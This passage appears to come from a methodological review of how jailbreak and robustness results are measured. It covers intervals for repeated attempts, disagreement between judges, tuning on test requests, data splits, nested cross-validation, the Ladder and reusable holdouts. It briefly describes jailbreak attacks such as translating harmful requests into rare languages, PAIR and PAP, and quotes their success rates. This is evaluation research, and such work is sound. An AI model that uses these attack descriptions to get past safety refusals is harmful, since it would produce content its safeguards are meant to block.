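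*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attempts, collects 100 responses for each of 100 HarmBench behaviours in every experimental condition. If all 10,000 responses were independent, the interval for the average success rate per response would be ±1 point. In the example above, it would be ±7.9 points. For the attack's performance on these particular 100 behaviours alone, the choice of behaviours adds no error and the interval is about ±0.6 points. Repetition is therefore very useful for measuring the effect of extra attempts on a fixed set, but much less useful for predicting results on a new one.

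Monteuuis and colleagues treat repeated runs as independent when they calculate their intervals. In an appendix, they multiply 1,000 prompts by five random seeds, which give five separate runs of the attack, and enter the result in the Wilson formula as 5,000 trials. Their next appendix assumes that each request has its own probability of success. If these probabilities differ, runs on the same request are correlated, with

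r = V/(p̄(1 − p̄)).

This gives r = 0.64 for the example with probabilities of 90% and 10%. With five runs per prompt, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.64 = 3.56, so the 5,000 trials carry as much information as about 1,400 independent ones.

The number of different requests is also unclear. Monteuuis and colleagues say they used a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful behaviours. A set of 1,000 harmful prompts from it would have to include several versions of the same behaviour. Elsewhere they attribute part of the variation in their results to a "small 10-prompt evaluation set". The table shows how much the number of different requests matters if trials on the same request have a correlation of 0.64.

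| Different requests | Trials per request | Total trials | Half-width if all trials are independent | Half-width with r = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 1.4 points | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 13.9 | 26 |

The last figure is rough because the normal approximation is poor for ten requests. Differently worded prompts for one behaviour may be less correlated than identical ones, which would narrow the interval in the middle row.

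### The judge's effect on the result

The choice of judge caused the largest disagreement in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. One attack translates a request into four languages that are rare in training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translates the answers back into English. The researchers tested it on 50 requests with each of three models, for 150 cases in total. A keyword judge, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, counted 144 successes (96.0%). A classifier trained on human preferences counted 94 (62.7%), and the language model Qwen3, given StrongREJECT's scoring instructions, counted 4 (2.7%). Translation ranked first of the eight attacks with the keyword judge and the classifier, and last with Qwen3.

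Many of the apparent successes were useless answers. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency*, a 2025 study of small language models, replaced keyword matching with a language-model judge after off-topic responses had also noticeably inflated its success rates.

A judge can also distort a comparison between models when it is equally accurate for both. Suppose that the true success rate is α, and that the judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of failures. The expected measured rate is

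tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models with the same true jailbreak success rate, 50%, and a judge that is right on 80% of responses from each. The measured rate is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. These rates would result if the judge counted 76% of successful jailbreaks and 16% of failed ones as successes for the first model, and 90% and 30% for the second. On 100 requests, the 14-point gap is about two standard errors. On 1,000, it would be more than six, and researchers would confidently conclude that one of two equally safe models was safer.

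Measured success rates also depend on which judge scores the responses. In a study cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, a jailbreak had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet according to a ChatGPT judge. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on about 5.3 million responses from ten attacks, run against 25 models on the same 300 HarmBench requests. The gap between the judges' success rates varied by attack and by model, with differences of up to 25% for specific attacks and 24% across models. The researchers had no human verdicts on these responses, so they couldn't determine which judge was right.

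A judge's mistakes matter more when an attack gets repeated attempts at each request. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses, and the mistakes are independent, an attack with 50 attempts per request will appear to succeed on 39% of requests even if it never works. Researchers should therefore test judges on the whole procedure, including the selection of the best response, not only on single responses.

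Monteuuis and colleagues try to exclude successes that depend on a chance verdict by requiring the judge to rate a response harmful ten times in a row. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points compared with a single verdict. The researchers conclude that single verdicts overstate success, but the drop alone doesn't show this, because the stricter rule also rejects real successes. A judge that recognises a harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, one verdict and ten gave the same success rate, but the judge could still be making the same mistake each time.

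Jailbreak success rates can mislead when some of the requests aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten in each of 16 categories. Of the ten about political activities, they found that one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibits, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The set's creators had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A high rate on these ten prompts may show only that the models answered reasonable questions.

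### Tuning on the reported requests

Many attacks search for a separate prompt for each request, including those in the test set. This is fair because a real attacker can do the same. But reporting an attack's success rate on the test requests is a problem if researchers also used those requests to choose the attack's general settings or train an attacking model.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used HarmBench's validation set as intended, choosing the best version of its attack on 41 validation behaviours and reporting final performance on 159 test behaviours. With only 41 behaviours, the chosen version may not be the best one. If ten versions all had a true success rate of 50% and independent errors, the highest measured rate would be about 12 percentage points too high on average. The test score avoids this bias, but the paper also used the 41 behaviours to compare versions of the attack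 with individual parts changed, and those results are much less precise than the test score.

Other papers separate development and test requests less clearly. *VERA* (2025) evaluates an attack on HarmBench and describes the benchmark as a set of 400 behaviours, which is the number of text behaviours in the validation and test sets combined. Including the validation behaviours is a problem only if the researchers tuned the attack on them, in which case up to a fifth of the requests behind the reported score would have influenced the attack.

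*SEMA* (2026) trains an attacking model on a random 80% of AdvBench, about 416 of its 520 requests. Unless it states otherwise, it reports success on all 520 for comparability with other methods. If the attack succeeded on 90% of the training requests and 80% of the other 104, the reported rate would be 88%, eight points above its rate on unfamiliar requests. *SEMA* also tests the attack on HarmBench, which is better evidence that it works on new requests. However, the two sets are similar, because Mazeika and colleagues modelled HarmBench's standard behaviours partly on AdvBench.

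Attacks can also be tuned to the judge. When they introduced HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier papers had evaluated attacks with the same measure the attacks were optimised for. Nguyen and colleagues disclose that Qwen3, the final judge in their study, also wrote the prompts for one attack, PAP, and guided the search in another, PAIR. PAP had the highest average success rate with Qwen3 as the judge, 52.7%, but only 6.7% with the classifier. The overlap may have helped PAP, but PAIR scored lower with Qwen3 (20.7%) than with the classifier (46.0%).

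## How should examples be divided and results reported?

Suppose a team has 500 independent examples and ten configurations of a defence, whose true accuracies are near 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The team needs some examples to choose a configuration and others to measure its accuracy. The table compares three splits, using the earlier model of tuning. The true gain is the chosen configuration's expected advantage in true accuracy over the average configuration.

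| Development | Test | True gain | Half-width of the test score's 95% interval | Attack runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 2.4 points | 4.9 points | 1,400 |
| 250 | 250 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 2,750 |
| 400 | 100 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 4,100 |

The last column assumes a separate attack for each configuration on each example. All ten configurations are evaluated on the development examples, and only the best one is then evaluated on the test examples.

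Moving examples from the test set to the development set always improves the expected choice but makes the test score less precise, so no ratio is best for both. Going from 100 to 250 development examples adds 0.8 points of true accuracy and widens the test score's interval by 1.3 points on each side. Going from 250 to 400 adds only 0.4 points and widens the interval by 3.6 points on each side. A company that will deploy the winner and publish nothing could use all 500 examples for choosing. Its expected gain would be 3.7 points, but the winner's score would be about 2.1 points too high on average. A benchmark's designers have more reason to favour the test set, because other people will quote their scores.

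None of the three test sets is large enough to confirm the gain. If the winner and an average configuration get different results on a fifth of examples, a paired test can reliably detect a gain of about 6 points with 400 examples, 8 with 250 and 12 with 100.

The balance between development and test examples depends on the number of configurations and the spread of their true scores. Going from 100 to 250 development examples adds 0.3 points with two configurations and 1.2 with fifty, while the test interval stays the same. With ten configurations, it adds about 0.2 points if the standard deviation of true scores is 1 point and about 1.1 if it is 5. If the standard deviation is 20, it adds only about 0.5, because the best configuration is then easy to find with either 100 or 250 examples.

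The split ratio matters much less when the pool is larger. With 5,000 examples, using 1,000 for development and 4,000 for testing gives a gain of 4.1 points and a half-width of 1.5, while the reverse split gives a gain of 4.5 points and a half-width of 3.1. With only 50 examples, an equal split gives a gain of 1.3 points and a half-width of about 20.

### Cross-validation and nested cross-validation

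Cross-validation uses every example for testing. The team divides the 500 examples into five groups, or folds, of 100. It trains a configuration on four folds, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. If the configurations need no training, as with different prompts for one chatbot, this is the same as scoring each one on all 500 examples.

The winner's cross-validation score is still too high, because the team picked it for being highest. Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the whole selection inside each round:

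1. Set aside one fold of 100 examples.
2. Compare the ten configurations on the other 400, with a second, inner cross-validation if they need training.
3. Score the winner on the 100 examples set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other four folds and average the five scores.
5. Run the same selection on all 500 examples to get the configuration to use.

*Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) describes this as ordinary cross-validation applied to a procedure that includes tuning. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that the five rounds may choose different configurations, so the average measures the selection procedure rather than any one configuration. In the example, the average would be slightly low because the team uses 400 examples to choose a configuration in each round (a gain of 3.5 points) and 500 at the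 end (3.7 points).

Plain cross-validation is least trustworthy at the sample sizes common in robustness work. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which it inflated performance estimates, increasingly so as more settings were searched and most severely with sample sizes in the low hundreds. Nested cross-validation removed the inflation but made the estimates more variable.

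The average of the five scores uses all 500 examples, which suggests a half-width of 4.4 points, narrower than for any of the three splits. That figure is too small because the rounds share most of their data. *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) tested intervals from a nested procedure on small classification problems. These intervals contained the true error more often than those from plain cross-validation, but their width varied erratically and they were too wide on small samples.

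All versions of a source item must stay in the same fold, in both the outer and the inner loop. Nesting doesn't correct the bias from an outer split that separates related examples. Suppose the 500 examples are 250 sentences in two versions each, with one version of every sentence in the development half and the other in the test half. If a configuration's results on the two versions have a correlation of 0.5, half of the selection optimism, or about 1.8 of 3.5 points, carries over to the test score.

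### Repeated random splits

A single split may give an unusually high or low score, so a team can repeat the division into development and test sets many times and see how much the scores vary. *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?* (2022) did this with three programs that find names in text. Over ten random splits, scores varied by 1–1.5% for two of the programs and by 4.2% for the third.

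Repeatedly splitting the same data doesn't add any examples, so the spread of scores between splits understates how much a single test score could change with new examples. For a configuration with 50% accuracy, the standard deviation of scores is 2.2 points across random halves of the same 500 examples, but 3.2 points across independent sets of 250.

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, argued that language researchers should use random splits to compare systems. They worried that years of work on one fixed split had favoured systems that happened to suit it. They ran six part-of-speech taggers, which are programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on, and reproduced the published ranking on the standard split of a collection of newspaper text. The Stanford tagger scored 97.35% and another, LAPOS, scored 97.22%, a significant difference. They then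 retrained the taggers on 20 random splits. The Stanford tagger was significantly better than LAPOS on only one split and scored lower on two. On a re-annotated version of the text, it was never significantly better and scored lower on 14 of the 20 splits.

The drop from a significant result to one significant result in twenty is partly due to the Bonferroni correction Gorman and Bedrick applied, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025 for 20 tests. The correction can't explain why the order reversed on some splits. The standard result may also have looked too certain, because the test treated 129,654 words as independent although they came from only 5,462 sentences.

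*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) replied that random splits also overestimate performance. On each of seven language tasks, systems did worse on new text from similar sources than on random splits. In detecting swapped words, a model made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but 45% fewer on new text. Rankings could also change. Removing one component from a tagger lowered its accuracy from 96.2% to 95.2% on random splits, but raised it from 92.7% to 93.0% on new text.

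Søgaard and colleagues recommend using several independent test sets or, if those are too expensive, deliberately biased splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Splits that made the training and test data as different as possible predicted results on new text better than random splits did, but still overestimated performance on four of the seven tasks.

The two papers mostly address different errors. Repeating a random split shows how much a result depends on how the examples were divided, but every split draws on the same pool, so none can show what happens on other data. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) concludes from this literature that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation. For a robustness benchmark, random splits by source item are suited to checking for luck in tuning, while testing performance on unfamiliar attacks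 calls for holding out whole attack types. Szymański and Gorman (2020) combined cross-validation with several data sets to estimate the probability that one system is better than another or practically equal to it.

### Discarding weak configurations early

Most attack runs in development go to configurations that will not be chosen. A team can avoid some of these runs by scoring all ten configurations on 100 examples, scoring only the best five on another 150, and choosing the one with the best total score on all 250. This takes 1,750 development runs instead of 2,500. In the running example, the first stage eliminates the configuration that would have won on all 250 examples only about 7% of the time, and the expected gain falls from 3.2 to about 3.1 points.

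A first stage with too few examples removes good configurations. With 25 examples, the eventual winner would drop out about a quarter of the time. With 10, the number planned for the first elimination round of the 2018 vision contest, it would drop out about a third of the time.

Using a weak attack in the first stage saves even more time but can eliminate the wrong configurations. For example, a first stage with AutoAttack could have kept the dummy-class defence described earlier and eliminated a more robust one.

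The compute time for each method depends heavily on whether the configurations need retraining. The table is based on 20 minutes per attack run, as for GCG, and excludes training.

| Method | Models trained | Attack runs | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged selection on 250, test on 250 | none | 2,000 | 28 days |
| One split, 250 and 250 | none | 2,750 | 38 days |
| Nested cross-validation or repeated splits, without retraining | none | 5,000 | 69 days |
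| 20 random splits (80% training, 10% development, 10% test) | 200 | 11,000 | 153 days |
| Nested cross-validation, five outer and two inner folds | 126 | 25,500 | 354 days |

If a team doesn't retrain its models, it can store each configuration's result on each example and reuse it in every split, so extra splits require no new runs. A team that retrains for every split must also attack each new model. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) uses the design with five outer and two inner folds as an illustration. Even without attacks, Gorman and Bedrick needed substantial computing resources to retrain their newest tagger 20 times.

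### The Ladder

If many people will use the same hidden set, its owner can limit what each score reveals. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes such a rule for machine learning competitions. The leaderboard stores a participant's lowest error rate so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a margin η, the participant sees the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the leaderboard shows the old one again, so the participant can't tell whether the submission was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

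An error rate can fall by η at most about 1/η times, so there are few different histories that a participant could see. This limits how closely later submissions can fit the hidden examples. For n examples and t submissions, the chance that the displayed error rate is more than ε + η from that of the truly best submission is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1).

Participants may base each submission on all earlier feedback in any way they like. For large n, the error shrinks roughly with the cube root of n, more slowly than the usual square root. With 500 examples, a 95% guarantee and the best choice of η, the bounds are very wide:

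| Feedback on 500 hidden examples | 10 submissions | 100 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Full scores, all submissions fixed in advance | ±7.7 points | ±9.1 points |
| Full scores, each submission may depend on earlier ones | ±24 | ±79 |
| Fresh examples for each submission (50 or 5) | ±24 | ±91 |
| The Ladder | ±37 | ±42 |

The Ladder's guarantee hardly weakens as submissions accumulate, so it is valuable for a long competition on a large set. But for ten submissions on 500 examples, it is weaker than the guarantee from giving each submission 50 fresh examples. Even with 10,000 hidden examples, the Ladder's bound for ten submissions is about 14 points.

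These limits assume the worst possible participant, and the Ladder did much better in experiments. Blum and Hardt simulated an attack that submits random answers, keeps the ones that score well and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels, an ordinary leaderboard gave the combined answers a strongly biased score, while the Ladder's bias stayed small. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition in which little overfitting had occurred, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

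For these experiments, Blum and Hardt replaced the fixed margin with one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best. If the two submissions differ on a fifth of examples, the margin is 2 percentage points with 500 examples and 4.5 with 100. A developer can apply the same rule privately by accepting a change only if it improves the score by more than the margin, though this protects less if the developer also looks at the rejected scores. Participants with several accounts weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

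### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed another way to reuse a hidden set. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, uses a public training set and a hidden holdout set. When a user asks for a model's accuracy, the algorithm compares the accuracies on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold plus random noise, it returns the public accuracy, so the user learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden accuracy plus noise. It stops answering once this has happened a fixed number of times.

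The noise makes the answers nearly independent of any single hidden example. This property, called differential privacy, keeps users from detecting individual examples and tuning a model to them. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer therefore grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them draw on the budget. A benchmark could use its public development set as the training set and its secret test set as the holdout.

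The guarantee requires a very large holdout set. Dwork and colleagues' formula calls for about a million hidden examples to answer ten questions to within 10 points with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. They chose simple constants over tight ones, so the true requirement is probably lower. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) observe in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* that worst-case bounds of this kind are often no better than simply splitting the sample. They developed intervals that depend on the questions actually asked and can be far narrower. A benchmark with a few hundred examples gets more protection from allowing very few test evaluations than from either algorithm's formal guarantee.

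### The dispute over fixed small subsets

Beyer and colleagues would prefer jailbreak researchers to test on full benchmarks, but where that is too expensive, they want datasets to come with small predefined test and development sets. A researcher who picks a new subset of 100 requests and compares an attack with eight older ones needs 900 attack runs. With a fixed subset and published results for each request, 100 runs might be enough, as long as the target model, its settings and the judge are the same. At 20 minutes per run, that would take about 33 hours instead of 300. Published results for each request also make a paired comparison possible.

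The drawback of a standard split is that everyone tunes to the same items. Gorman and Bedrick argue that journals and conferences make this worse, because they publish few papers that don't report an improvement on that split.

Recent experiments suggest that tuning on the test set can do little damage. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on two image and signal benchmarks and three GLUE tasks. In each run, they tried 30 random configurations and compared the one that scored best on the validation set with the one that scored best on the test set. Tuning on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1–0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0–1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller data set. The same configuration scored best on both sets in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs but only 12% of the MRPC runs. Both ways of tuning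 ranked the model types identically on three benchmarks, and on the other two a single pair of neighbours swapped places.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers may freely tune on the test set if they disclose it. Their evidence supports this for comparisons in which every method gets the same number of tries. Papers that use a public subset of jailbreak requests rarely meet that condition, and a team that tries 200 prompts has an advantage over one that tries five. The experiments also used only random search, rather than adaptive tuning, and included no adversarial attacks. With 250 examples and the ten configurations from the start of this section, tuning on the test set would inflate the score by about 3.5 points, more than twice the largest effect they found on MRPC.

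A fixed subset is most useful for development and for quick comparisons of large effects. A benchmark can keep a separate, larger set for final claims, as HarmBench does, or replace the subset from time to time and rerun the main baselines.

### What to report

Readers can judge a robustness score much better if the paper gives the following details:

- The exact set and version behind each score. A development score can look like an official test score, as in the ChatGPT study's table of AdvGLUE results.
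- The number of independent source items as well as the number of examples. If 500 examples come from 100 sentences, they may carry little more information than 100 examples.
- The number of configurations tried, including abandoned ones. If all are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of two will look about 1.8 points too good on 250 development examples, and the best of 100 about 7.9.
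- The rule for choosing the winner, and whether the team fixed it in advance. In the 2017 image competition, the defence with the best average accuracy was not the one with the best worst-case accuracy.
- The attack and its budget in each phase, including steps, attempts per example and the judge. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at equal budgets or equal success rates, since otherwise a higher success rate may only reflect more computation.
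- A 95% interval and the method used to calculate it, with a correction for related examples. Without one, readers can't tell whether a two-point lead means anything.
- The paired result, given as the number of examples on which only the new method succeeded and the number on which only the old one did. Readers can't work these out from two percentages.
- The number of times the team scored any configuration on the test set. A single evaluation gives an unbiased score, but the best of ten doesn't.
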